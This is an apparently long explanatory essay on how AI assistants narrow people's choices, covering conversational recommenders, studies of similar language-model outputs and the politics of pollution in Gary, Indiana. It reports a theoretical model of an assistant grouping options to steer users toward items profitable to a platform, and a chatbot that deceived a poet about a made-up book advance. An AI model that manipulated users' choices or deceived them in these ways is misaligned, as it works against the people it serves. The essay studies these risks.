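The result also depends on how she chooses between categories. She takes P and gets 10 if she looks for the category with the best single option, but takes Q if she wants to avoid the worst option. If she compares averages, the grouping matters too, though she loses the option worth 10 in only one of the three ways to split the four options into pairs. She still gets it if the assistant pairs it with the option worth 7 or the one worth 6.

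### Assistants that narrow a search with questions

Asking questions is often an efficient way to find what someone wants. *Lending Interaction Wings to Recommender Systems with Conversational Agents* (2023) describes a system that tries to split the remaining candidates in half with each question, weighting them by how relevant they seem. Ten questions that each halved the number of hotels would reduce 1,024 to one. The system asks whether the user's preferred hotel price is at least a certain amount, because asking about exact prices one by one would take too long. *SAPIENT* (2024), another conversational recommender, often asks two questions and then makes two recommendations. If a recommendation fails, it may ask one or two more questions before trying again.

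These questions are harmless if they concern real requirements. Someone who can't pay more than $150 loses nothing when the assistant drops every hotel above that price. A question like "casual or fine dining?" is riskier, because a person who usually prefers casual restaurants may still like one fine restaurant best, and her answer would eliminate it.

The economist Martino Banchio gives a similar example in an article for Bocconi University. An assistant asks a user about meat or fish, style and budget until she feels that it has chosen the restaurant for her. The article draws on *Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026), a theoretical study that models an assistant whose aims may differ from the user's. The platform behind the assistant might want advertising revenue, but it might also want to promote safety or a balanced range of sources.

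In each round of the model, the assistant divides the remaining items into groups. The user learns each group's average value to her but cannot see the items inside unless a group has only one. She picks the group with the highest average, and the rounds continue until one item is left. The assistant knows what each item is worth to the platform but not to the user. At first, the user doesn't know what the items are worth to her either.

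The user never ends with an item worth less to her than the average of the whole set. Each time the assistant splits a group, she picks the part with the highest average, which is at least as high as the average of the group before the split. But an assistant that knew her values could steer her to any item at or above the overall average. In the example with P and Q, the overall average is 6, so it could get her to take the item worth 10, 7 or 6, if ties go to the platform, but not the item worth 1. To get her to take the item worth 7, it only has to ask whether she wants that item or something else. The other three average about 5.67, so she takes it.

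With ten items worth 1 to 10, the assistant could bring about any of five outcomes, the worst worth 6. A composer that knows her ranking and shows her only three of the ten items has more control, because it can leave her with an item worth 3. Questions give an assistant less power than a short menu does, provided that every item stays in one of the groups.

The assistant also loses much of its control if it does not know what the user wants. Banchio and colleagues look for the strategy that guarantees it the largest share of what an all-knowing assistant would earn. They find that offering one item at a time against "something else" works at least as well as asking anything more elaborate, but the order of the items has to be partly random.

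Suppose four items each bring the platform $100 and a fifth brings $1. The user values the fifth item at 4, the second at 1 and the others at 0. An all-knowing assistant would open with the second item. The other four also average 1, so the user accepts the tie and the platform gets $100. If an assistant always opens with the first item, the user refuses that item. The remaining four now average 1.25, so the second item is no longer good enough. The user will end with the fifth, which brings the platform $1.

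Any fixed opening can fail like this with some user. If the assistant opens with one of the four $100 items at random, it has a one-in-four chance of offering the right one, and the platform earns at least $25.75 on average. With n items, the guaranteed share is slightly more than 1/(n − 1), or about 1% for 101 items. This guarantee is for the least favourable user, so an assistant may do much better with most people.

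Banchio and colleagues also prove that the user never regrets an earlier choice of group, because the group she turned down never looks better than everything she sees next. But this concerns only averages. The person who chose Q over P has no regret in this sense, but she never learns that P contained her favourite.

Users are better protected if they can leave. A user may have a good alternative elsewhere, though the assistant doesn't know how good, and she will leave if nothing the assistant offers looks better. The platform then earns nothing, so the assistant sometimes has to show a longer list and give every item some chance of being shown alone. In the five-item case, the platform's guaranteed share falls from almost 26% to about 21%, according to the study's equations.

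Whether hiding items helps the platform depends largely on whether the user knows that something is missing. If she knows nothing about the hidden items and keeps using the assistant whatever it offers, the platform does best by showing only its most profitable item. Like an Oregon voter, she then gets a single option, but she has no fallback if she rejects it. If she can tell how good the hidden items are on average and can get them elsewhere, hiding them never helps the platform.

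The result about random order is a weak argument against telling users how an assistant chooses its questions. Banchio draws a policy lesson from it in his article, arguing that a fully predictable algorithm is fragile and that this bears on demands for full transparency. But the fragility is a problem for the platform, since in the five-item case the predictable assistant fails to steer the user and she gets her favourite. The platform could also publish its probabilities without losing its guarantee, because the guarantee already covers the worst possible user for those probabilities.

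The model leaves out much of what people do in real conversations. A user can name a restaurant herself, go back to a category she rejected, or ask for the whole list. She usually can't work out the exact average of restaurants she hasn't seen. Banchio and colleagues call their paper a theoretical exercise. It shows what steering could achieve under clear assumptions, not how much existing assistants steer.

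Tests of existing assistants have looked at a different question. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) examined whether 25 language models ask for clarification when a request lacks crucial information. Another language model scored each reply out of 10, taking off four points if the questions missed the most important unknown. Sturgeon and colleagues generally count clarifying questions as support for the user's agency, but accept that experienced users may prefer an immediate answer based on assumptions.

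This scoring rewards an assistant for asking about the right thing, but it doesn't account for which options the answer will eliminate. An assistant that asked "P or Q?" could get full marks even if the user's answer eliminated her best option. Naming the most promising item in each category would serve her better, because she would then compare 10 with 7, but the assistant can do that only if it already has a good idea of what she likes.

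## Air pollution in Gary, Indiana: an issue that was not raised

The flying club started with a full list of fleets and eliminated most of them by vote. In Gary, Indiana, a steel city, smoke control stayed off the agenda for years without anyone voting against it. Matthew Crenson tried to explain why in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971).

Crenson compared Gary with its neighbour, East Chicago. The two cities had similar populations and equally dirty air, but East Chicago passed an ordinance to clean its air in 1949, while Gary did not act until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organization when it passed the ordinance. Gary had a strong party organization and one dominant employer, U.S. Steel, which had built the city.

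In Crenson's account, as Lukes summarizes it, U.S. Steel's reputation for power at first kept anyone from raising the issue. For some years afterward, attempts to raise it failed. When the threat of state or federal action finally helped bring about an ordinance, the company still influenced its contents. U.S. Steel seldom intervened directly. One activist recalled that its executives would agree that air pollution was terrible and then do nothing for or against a law. "If only there had been a fight," he said, "then something might have been accomplished!"

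### How a silent company can affect the agenda

An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a council member thinks an ordinance is worth 10 to the city if U.S. Steel stays, but would cost the city 90 if the company left. If q is the chance that it would leave, the expected value of the ordinance is:

10 × (1 − q) − 90 × q = 10 − 100q

He will raise the issue only if he thinks q is below 10%, even if the true chance is zero. The company doesn't have to do anything to maintain his belief, and he won't find out whether it's wrong unless he proposes the ordinance.

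Now suppose the city has four equal employers and he fears one would leave. The loss is then 22.5, and he will raise the issue as long as he thinks the chance of that loss is below about 31%. This may be part of why East Chicago acted first.

In the example, the company does better by staying silent than by promising to stay, which would reduce q to zero. Silence may also be better for the company than a threat, which would give activists an opponent to argue with in public.

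A threat also leaves evidence. *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"* (Indiana Historical Bureau, 2018), a history of a smelting plant in nearby Hammond and Whiting, quotes a 1969 complaint by Carl Weigand, an air pollution official in the area. He said that a company sometimes only had to call a councilman or city hall and mention that "we could move this operation", and pollution rules would go unenforced. A researcher could look for a record of such a call or ask the councilman about it. But if the councilman expects the call and drops the matter before anyone makes it, the only evidence is what he remembers thinking.

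Dahl's formula is also hard to apply here, because U.S. Steel mostly did not act. The useful comparison is between Gary and a similar city without one dominant company. East Chicago approximates that city, but its party politics also differed from Gary's.

### The comparison of 51 cities

Crenson therefore used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. He compared how far air pollution had become an issue in each city with four other factors: industry's reputation for power, whether industry had spoken about dirty air, the strength of the local party organization, and the other issues that occupied the city.

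Air pollution was less likely to become a political issue where industry had a reputation for power, and also less likely where industry kept silent. Crenson's explanation depends on what local leaders believed about industry, so reputation is a better measure of power here than in many other studies, where people can be wrong about who runs their city.

Strong parties also generally made the issue less likely to be raised. Crenson reasoned that clean air benefits everyone a little, so it gives party leaders no specific favours to hand out, while its costs fall on a few companies that will resist. But where industry had a strong reputation for power, a strong party made the issue more likely to be raised, apparently because party leaders could use the issue to bargain for industry's influence. Gary had both a strong party and a powerful industry. If the pattern applied there, its party organization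 does not explain the delay, which strengthens the case that U.S. Steel does.

Crenson also found that cities concerned with business and industrial development tended to ignore dirty air. An issue can therefore fall off the agenda because people are busy promoting another one, even if they don't oppose the first.

These correlations have another possible explanation. More residents may have depended on industry for work in the places where it looked powerful, and they may have sincerely preferred to leave it alone.

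### The objection that countless things do not happen

Nelson Polsby, a political scientist who defended Dahl's methods, had raised a more general problem in *Community Power and Political Theory* (1963). Every event has endless alternatives that did not happen, so a researcher needs a rule for deciding which matter. Polsby would accept outcomes that a significant number of residents wanted but did not get, but not those that an outside observer chose without regard to what residents wanted or did.

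Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, complained that nobody, including the scholars who introduced the idea, had done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions. He blamed the concept itself, which he thought made unrealistic assumptions about political life and required data that were hard or impossible to get. He also thought the data researchers could collect would not support sensible conclusions. Crenson's book, published the same year, weakens the complaint about missing research but does not refute his other objections.

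Water pollution in Gary shows why the objection should be taken seriously. U.S. Steel's mill poured more than 600 million gallons of water a day into the Grand Calumet River and Lake Michigan, yet water pollution was not a public issue in the city until Richard Hatcher campaigned for mayor in 1967. Greer (1974), in *Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters*, points out that Gary drew its drinking water from three miles out in the lake, while the mill's waste flowed away from the city and reached Chicago's water system three or four days later. Gary's residents therefore had less reason to complain about the water than about the air, and the company's influence may not explain their silence.

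Hatcher won election after promising a water pollution ordinance, but he did not get one passed. Greer gives several reasons. Hatcher lacked a majority on the council and did not control the Board of Health, his aides gave the matter a low priority, the public was not pressing for action, and officials knew little about the state of the river. Greer also cites a "tacit fear" of a dispute with U.S. Steel, mostly because officials thought the company might leave.

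Later events show that some of these explanations can't be the whole story. In 1971 Hatcher was able to appoint a health commissioner, Herschel Bornstein, who obtained a search warrant and took samples from the river beside the mill. Hatcher also gained a majority on the council. He still took no action on an ordinance, and Bornstein resigned, partly because he felt that City Hall hadn't supported him. Fear of the company, low priority and weak public demand remain possible explanations, but Greer's evidence doesn't show how much each mattered.

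### Which replies succeed for Gary

The comparison with East Chicago answers Polsby's point about countless alternatives. Gary also never banned cars or moved its schools underground, but that needs no explanation, because similar cities didn't either. East Chicago, next door, had adopted smoke control, which shows that a steel city could pass an ordinance and suggests that people much like Gary's residents wanted one.

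There is also evidence of a suppressed demand. Activists in Gary wanted a law and tried for years to get the company to take a position, so the case meets Polsby's own standard for that period. The evidence is much weaker for the earlier years, when nobody had raised the issue. The activist who remarked on the lack of a fight was also recalling events from the losing side and may have overestimated the effect of the company's evasiveness.

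The hardest part is showing what would have happened otherwise. Lukes thinks it more than plausible that informed residents would have chosen not to be poisoned, but he assumes that cleaner air would not have meant losing their jobs. Greer's account makes that assumption less safe. He writes that the fear of losing the mill had some basis, because the cost of pollution controls was often a factor when managers decided to phase out older steel mills. A resident who wanted clean air but wanted to keep the mill more might have agreed with the council's silence.

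The mill survived the 1962 ordinance and was still part of the country's largest integrated steel complex in the early 1970s. But U.S. Steel had influenced the ordinance's contents, so the mill's survival shows only that a rule the company could tolerate was feasible. Gary could probably have passed a mild ordinance earlier if its politicians had been less afraid of U.S. Steel, but the case that it could have passed a strict one is much weaker. The evidence also doesn't establish how much of the 13-year gap between the two cities' actions was due to the company.

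### Showing that an AI system kept an option from someone

The same dispute arises if a transport official complains that an AI system never offered her a parking charge. The system also left out thousands of other plans, most of them useless. To show that it kept this one from her, a researcher needs evidence of three things:

1. The option was feasible. The city had the legal power to raise parking charges, and the money would have covered the gap in the bus budget. A similar city that did it would be good evidence.
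2. The official would have chosen it, or at least seriously considered it. The best test is to show it to her, or to officials in similar jobs, next to the plans that the system drafted. It is weaker to ask her once the cuts have become unpopular, since by then almost any alternative looks attractive.
3. The system's design or output explains why it was missing. If human planners with the same instructions also leave it out, the cause may be the instructions or the habits of the profession.

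The third point is easier to test for a drafting system than for a city. Nobody could rerun the 1950s in Gary without U.S. Steel, but a researcher can give the same budget to the same system many times and change one thing. Suppose the system's instructions tell it to propose only changes to bus services. With that line in place, none of 50 sets of plans includes a parking charge. Without it, 30 of 50 do. When researchers show the charge to 20 officials along with the other plans, eight choose it. The figures are invented, but the calculation would be the same with real ones:

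effect of the instruction = (0.6 − 0) × 0.4 = 0.24

The instruction would change the final choice in about one budget in four. This estimate assumes that the charge is equally attractive whatever the other options are. It also doesn't count officials who would have seriously considered the charge and then rejected it, though they too lost the chance to consider it.

The option may be missing for quite different reasons, which call for different evidence.

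| Why the option is missing | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate exclusion | The city told the system not to propose new charges | The option returns when the researcher removes the instruction |
| Anticipated rejection | Officials turned down charges in the past, and the system's drafts now omit them | The option returns when the brief describes an official who is open to charges |
| Nobody thought of it | No draft has ever mentioned parking | The option stays missing under every brief, but the system can work out the details once someone names it |

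When someone deliberately excludes an option, the power belongs to whoever wrote the instruction. It is harder to say who holds the power when the system omits an option because it predicts rejection. If it leaves out parking charges because the official using it always rejects them, she has most of the control. But it may have learned to omit them from years of memos in which planners avoided upsetting downtown shopkeepers. The shopkeepers then play the role that U.S. Steel played in Gary, though they may never have mentioned parking or known that the system exists. They may no longer even object to the charges, but nobody will find out while the option stays off the menu.

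If nobody thought of the option, it is doubtful that anyone exercised power. Lukes argues, however, that a drug company has power over the people who take its dangerous drug even if it did not know of the danger, because it could have found out. Cigarette companies did not have this power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. A developer who could have compared the system's plans with what other cities did is more like the drug company. If no city had tried the option, the developer has a better excuse.

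### "The Illusion of Opting"

In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues more broadly that the problem begins before anyone draws up a list of options. Ji takes the word "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. To opt is to make a life-changing choice that is hard to reverse, while aware of the alternatives one is giving up. Someone can select from a list without opting in this sense, for instance by drifting into a career one small step at a time.

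Ji argues that AI systems help determine what a choice is about before a person makes it. An institution needs something it can measure, so merit becomes a score, need becomes a predicted cost, and opportunity becomes an eligibility threshold. Schools, employers and welfare agencies then act on these measures. By the time a person chooses, she is working from an institution's description of what is "realistic, responsible, risky, or worth attempting". She may feel free and have many options, but no longer see some futures as possible choices.

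This is a fair description of Gary's City Hall, where officials thought it unrealistic to press U.S. Steel. Shaping people's wants could also make the test for a missing option fail, because a student who has already accepted that medicine is unrealistic for her may turn it down even when a researcher adds it to her list.

But Ji's two opening examples don't show this. In one, a chatbot told a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poetry that it had negotiated a 100,000-yuan advance for his poems, and sent him to meet an agent who never came. The chatbot deceived him by adding an option that did not exist, but it did not remove a real one. In the other, a student chooses computer science because AI makes it look valuable, while AI also reduces the simple programming work that beginners used to do. She has misjudged an option or had bad luck, but nothing in the example shows that a system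 hid a better one.

Ji's argument is conceptual, offers no new data, and is hard to test in parts. Ji holds that the illusion can arise even when people have many options and don't feel coerced, so finding many options or satisfied users would not count against it. Wolfinger's complaint about data applies here too. Ji accepts that teachers, parents and banks also tell people what is realistic, so a researcher would have to compare students who use an AI adviser with similar students who don't. The AI's description of what is realistic may also be correct. A student with a 2% chance of admission is better off knowing it, provided she can still apply.

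The claim can be tested when the description is wrong. Suppose an adviser tells students below a certain score that a college is unrealistic, and puts their chance of admission at 5% when it is really 30%. If they all believe it, none of them apply, so the college has no admissions results that could correct the estimate. A researcher could look for students with the same scores who applied anyway, perhaps at a school without the adviser, and see how many got in. Ji proposes that institutions keep lasting records of the assumptions behind AI recommendations and let people revisit decisions that relied on them. Such records would at least show who set the threshold and on what evidence, which nobody in Gary had to write down.

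## Options that language models rarely propose

Researchers have to know to look for a parking charge before they can show that an AI system left it out of a transport official's options. Another approach is to ask a model the same open question many times and see how much its answers vary. If hundreds of drafts contain the same few plans, officials who rely on the model will choose among those plans, even if nobody told the model to leave anything out.

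Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,070 questions from real chatbot conversations, all with many possible good answers. More than half were requests for creative writing, and about 15% were requests for ideas. They put 100 of these questions to more than 70 language models, 50 times each, and described the results for 25 of the models in detail.

The answers were compared using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is close to 1 for answers that are nearly the same and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

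When a model answered the same question 50 times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

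### How to read a similarity of 0.8

Answers paired at random, mostly from different questions, scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Some of the gap between those scores and 0.8 is expected, because any two sensible answers to the same question will share a topic and some vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues call the random pairs a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a fairer baseline by comparing pairs of the original answers that responded to the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-question pairs in one of the tests by Jiang and colleagues. The answers were therefore more alike than different ideas would be, but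 the difference was much smaller than in the comparison with random pairs. The least similar pairs of models averaged 0.71, no closer than two different ideas.

A count of the ideas themselves is easier to interpret. Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time and described two main groups of answers, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of those answers, 90% contained a river and only 3% involved weaving. The rest used many different comparisons, each of them rare. In their own test with 15 newer models, 80.5% of 750 answers contained a river.

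Answers about time were among the least varied for the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so other questions would probably give a less extreme result. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often they still do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online workers but did not use it as a baseline, because they suspected language models had written most of the answers.

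### Asking several models

An official who distrusts one model's list of bus plans might ask five models. How much this helps depends on whether they tend to omit the same things. Suppose each model proposes a parking charge for 10% of budgets. If their omissions are unrelated, the chance that at least one of the five proposes it is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

But if all five propose the charge for the same tenth of budgets and none do for the others, the chance that she sees it is still 10%. Five lists would then give her little more choice than one and take five times as long to read. She might also see the same plan on every list and mistake this for five independent recommendations.

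Real models are probably somewhere in between. If each answer about time has a 90% chance of containing a river, all five models will offer one about 60% of the time, even when their answers are otherwise independent. Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers that 25 models gave to each question and found that the 50 most similar came from about eight models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this number would be one if every model had its own distinct answers, and about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer.

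Asking several models is still worthwhile when it costs little. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) found that pooling product ideas from several companies' models increased their variety, though the ideas from one company's models were less varied than people's to begin with. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that it would be foolish not to try five models.

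### Better ideas and less variety

Experiments on people who use AI often find that their ideas get better but also more alike. In the preprint *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. One group worked alone, another first saw five metaphors from GPT-4o, and a third thought of their own metaphor and used AI only to help explain it. Another 351 people then rated the results from 0 to 100 without knowing who had used AI.

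Native English speakers who saw the AI's metaphors scored about 5 points higher for novelty and surprise than those who worked alone, and 3 points higher for how well the metaphor fit and how clearly they explained it. Non-native speakers gained almost 4 points for fit and explanation but had no clear gain in novelty. Weak metaphors improved more in novelty than strong ones.

Both groups' metaphors also became more alike. Dong and Yakura measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others on its topic. AI suggestions raised this similarity from 0.42 to 0.46 for native speakers and from 0.40 to 0.45 for non-native speakers. It did not change significantly for people who used AI only for the explanation. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) similarly found that people refining an idea of their own produced less varied ideas when the model led the conversation or made suggestions.

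In one experiment, people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Only 6% of the ideas from ChatGPT users were unique, compared with 100% of those from people who didn't use it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) calls this the extreme case among the tasks in that study. Nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle", according to Axios' *Study* (2025). The experiment used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old, and the percentages depend on how similar two ideas must be to count as overlapping.

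A loss of variety across people can matter even when no individual gets a worse menu. In the earlier example with ten options, choosing from a random menu of three gave an average result of 8.25. If ten city officials each get their own random menu, the chance that none of them sees a particular option is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If they all get the same random menu, the chance is 70%. Each official can expect 8.25 either way, but with the shared menu the ten cities will try at most three plans, and nobody will find out how the other seven would have worked.

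### People also think of few options

One objection is that an official working alone might not think of ten plans, or even three. To test this, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each and gave GPT-4o the same task in 99 separate sessions. They excluded another 22 people who spent too much time on other screens and might have been using AI.

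Different ideas can have similar embeddings just because they are worded alike, so Deng and colleagues sorted the ideas into categories instead. They gave each idea one label for the area of fitness, one for the psychological need and one for the type of product, from 28 categories in total.

| Measure | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| New categories per additional idea within one list | 1.02 | 1.02 |
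| Categories in the first ideas from ten lists | 14.3 | 8.7 |
| Categories in all 100 ideas from ten lists | 26.3 | 18.8 |
| Different combinations of labels in all 99 lists | 208 | 89 |

People's later ideas stayed as close to their earlier ones as the model's did, so one person's list was no more varied than one of GPT-4o's. But different people started with different kinds of ideas, while the model tended to start with the same kind every time. An official who replaces her own list with the model's may therefore lose no variety, but if two hundred officials do so, they will have fewer different options among them.

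She might do better by adding the model's list to her own. Deng and colleagues did not test this, since they compared people against a model, not people with and without its help. A longer list is likely to include something she would have missed, but seeing examples can limit what she thinks of next. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of research on AI's psychological effects, describes a design task in which people who used the image generator Midjourney produced less varied designs than people with no aid, and often copied elements from the generated images. She may therefore be able to protect her own ideas by writing them down before she looks at the model's.

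### Products, business strategy and dilemmas

Most research on the variety of AI output uses creative tasks, and much less concerns policy or medical plans. Product ideas are closer to practical decisions because people can say whether they would buy the result. Terwiesch and colleagues compared people's and GPT-4's ideas for products under $50 for college students. The model's ideas were seven times as likely to rank in the top tenth by purchase intent, but less varied. When the researchers had AI rewrite people's ideas in its own style, purchase intent hardly changed, so better writing does not explain the model's advantage.

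A company that needs one good product might sensibly accept this loss of variety. The loss matters more if its competitors use the same model, or if the best product is a kind the model rarely suggests.

Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, asked models about seven common tensions in business strategy. The models mostly preferred making a distinctive product over competing on price, using AI to assist workers over replacing them, and long-term plans over short-term ones, even when the researchers changed the details of the company. The researchers supplied the options, so the study doesn't show that models would leave out the less favored ones when writing their own list. But a model with such consistent preferences would leave them out if it listed only its top few strategies.

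A missing option matters only if someone might have chosen it. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), researchers added two options to moral dilemmas that originally had two responses: a compromise and an option that reframed the problem. People chose the compromise most often. Offering only the original responses would have hidden what many of them preferred, though a compromise is easier to describe than to carry out.

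### Why the answers converge

Jiang and colleagues do not establish the cause, but they mention that developers may share training data or train their models on text that other models wrote.

Language models rarely propose some options partly because of how they generate text. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word and picks one at random according to these probabilities. Suppose each bus plan is a single word, and service cuts have a probability of 80%, higher fares 15% and parking charges 5%. Parking charges would appear in one draft out of 20. But Jiang and colleagues used a common setting called top-p, set to 0.9, which keeps the most likely words until they cover at least 90% of the probability and discards the rest. Service cuts and higher fares together cover 95%, so parking charges would never appear, and the share of service cuts would rise to 84%.

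Deng and colleagues point out that each person knows only a small part of what humanity knows. A birdwatcher might propose a hiking app that follows migrating birds, while a software engineer might want to turn exercise into a game. A model learns from texts by both, but every new session starts from the same pooled probabilities, which make the birdwatcher's idea unlikely to come up.

Training on human ratings may make this worse. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), raters tend to prefer familiar text, so training on their ratings makes typical answers more likely. Jiang and colleagues found a related problem in reward models, which stand in for human raters during training. They collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers, and the reward models agreed less with people when people considered the answers about equally good. A reward model may therefore score one answer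 above others that people like equally, and training will then make the language model more likely to give that answer.

Evidence is mixed on whether newer models propose more varied ideas. When Deng and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-5.6 Sol, the first ideas from ten sessions covered 4.2 categories, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o. The minimum is three, which would mean that all ten ideas had the same labels. Deng and colleagues suspect that training towards a single preferred answer reduced the variety, but the two models differ in many other ways. Among the models that Terwiesch and colleagues compared, however, more recent ones produced more varied ideas.

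Refusals are a less likely cause of these results, since Jiang and colleagues filtered out toxic requests before choosing their questions. Refusals could still affect which options appear on other menus. If a developer trains a model to avoid recommending layoffs, for example, layoffs may be missing from every budget plan it drafts, and the official choosing among the plans may not realize why.

The prompt can also rule out most options before the model starts, as the earlier instruction to propose only changes to bus services did. An official who asks how to cut services, rather than how to close a budget gap, narrows the options in the same way. The lack of variety then comes more from her question than from the model.

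### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to raise a setting called the temperature, which makes the model's choices more random by evening out the probabilities. At a temperature of 2, the probability of the parking charge in the example would rise from 5% to about 15%, if nothing cut off the less likely words. But the setting affects every word of a draft, including those that must be predictable. When Dong and Yakura used GPT-4o mini at this temperature to imitate their human writers, about one word in seven was gibberish. Jiang and colleagues tried a method called min-p, which removes very unlikely words and so should allow a high temperature. The answers remained similar, with 81% of pairs scoring above 0.7 for similarity.

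Changing the prompt damages the text less. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The most effective wordings reduced the share of answers with the most common idea from 48% to about 35%, excluding answers that the labelling model could not classify. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and the share of unclassifiable answers rose from 20% to around 40%. The researchers did not test whether the new answers were good.

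Asking for several options at once may help more. Schaeffer and colleagues found 37 different comparisons in their set of 750 metaphors about time, and 26 of these appeared only in answers that offered more than one metaphor. Verbalized Sampling is a technique for prompting a model to give several answers with a probability for each, so that a user or a program can pick among them. The probabilities are the model's estimates of how likely each answer is, not how good it is, so a 5% next to the parking charge would be no reason to reject it.

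It is unclear whether asking a model for a list of answers with probabilities works better than asking for the list alone. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two approaches on simple questions with many answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, a plain request for all the answers reached 92.8% coverage, while the original Verbalized Sampling prompt, which asks for probabilities, reached 77.6%. A modified version of that prompt did slightly better than the plain request with a smaller model, Llama 8B, but worse with GPT-4o.

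Deng and colleagues had more success by giving each session a different persona. When the personas were randomly chosen ordinary people, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, GPT-4o's 99 lists covered 208 combinations of labels, the same number as the human lists. When the personas were famous fitness entrepreneurs, the lists covered only 164. But using a persona also made each individual list narrower, so this method works better for a group than for an official who uses a single persona. To address this, Deng and colleagues had the model write short titles, revise them to be more different from each other, and then describe the ideas in full. Combining these steps with ordinary personas produced more variety than people did.

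Besides changing the prompt, which anyone can do, developers can change how the model is trained. *PRISM* (2026) describes methods that reward rare answers, and notes that adding more varied examples is not enough if training still reduces them to one dominant pattern.

Another option is to generate far more ideas than a person could. Terwiesch and colleagues found that coverage kept improving from 100 AI ideas to 1,000 and came close to the human level, although AI rarely reached some areas that people had explored. But no official will read 1,000 bus plans, so someone has to shorten the list. If the official asks the same model for the best three, it may pick the usual plans again. She could instead remove the plans that are illegal or too expensive and draw three at random from the rest. That would give the parking charge the same chance as any other remaining plan, but it would also let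 in some weaker plans.

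## A wildfire game in which AI removes some of the player's moves

An experiment with a computer game suggests that shortening people's list of options can leave them better off, even when they can't overrule it.

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play 16,000 games in which a wildfire spreads over a map of ten by ten tiles. At each step the player puts out one burning tile, which leaves it burnt. The other burning tiles each have a 10% to 90% chance of setting fire to a healthy tile beside them, depending on how many trees the healthy tile has. A tile the player doesn't put out burns for three steps. The game ends when nothing is burning, and the player's score is the number of healthy tiles left.

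In most games the player could put out only some of the burning tiles. An AI agent scored each burning tile, and the game faded those that scored too low, which the player could still see but not select. The faded tiles gave the player a clue that options were missing, which an official who never hears of the parking charge does not have.

The researchers trained the agent, a neural network, on 150,000 games to save as many tiles as possible. Its score for a tile estimates how the game will go if that tile is put out now and the agent makes all the later moves. A person would be making those moves instead, so the scores were slightly wrong for this purpose.

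### The rule for keeping a move

The system scales the scores so that the best burning tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It always keeps the best tile, and keeps another if:

scaled score + boost ≥ best score − ε

Here ε (epsilon) is the margin, a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. The boost is a small random number, which can be ignored at first.

Suppose five tiles are burning, with scores of 1.00, 0.95, 0.91, 0.70 and 0, and the margin is 0.10. The cutoff is 0.90, so the player may choose among the first three tiles. With a margin of 0, she could only carry out the agent's first choice. With a margin of 1, she could choose any of the five, as she could without the agent.

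The boost is below 0.01 about two-thirds of the time and almost never above 0.03. It makes no difference in this example, because the fourth tile would need a boost of 0.20. If the margin were 0.08, however, the third tile would fall short by 0.01, and the boost would keep it on the menu about one time in three. Because of the boost, a tile's chance of staying on the menu rises gradually as the margin widens, rather than all at once. The average result then also changes gradually, which makes it easier to search for the best margin.

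If the system scales the scores at every step, as the rule seems to require, a very bad option can leave the player with more choice even though she is never allowed to take it. Suppose the agent's estimate of her losses is 40, 41 or 42 tiles, depending on which of three fires she puts out. The scaled scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, so a margin of 0.10 leaves her only the best option, although the three barely differ. If the estimate for the worst option were 80 tiles instead of 42, the middle one would score 0.975 and stay available. Straitouri and colleagues used one margin for the whole game and suggest that a margin that varied with the situation might work better.

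### The search for the best margin

Before the main experiment, 30 volunteers played 200 games without help. The researchers built simulated players that performed about as well as the volunteers and tested them with many margins. The simulated players did best with margins of 0.3 or less, so the main experiment tested that range in steps of 0.01 and larger margins at wider intervals. Participants played 400 games at each margin, and each person played ten games with a mixture of margins.

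The researchers also designed a method that should need fewer games to find the best margin. It divides the range of margins in half and tries the midpoint of each half. It then drops any interval whose average result is well below the best, halves those that remain, and repeats with more games per midpoint. In a test on results they had already collected, the method came closer to the best margin than spreading the same number of games evenly. But the run they illustrate had a budget of 30,000 games, nearly twice as many as people had played, and a fire service would struggle to collect that many real outcomes.

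### How much the players contributed

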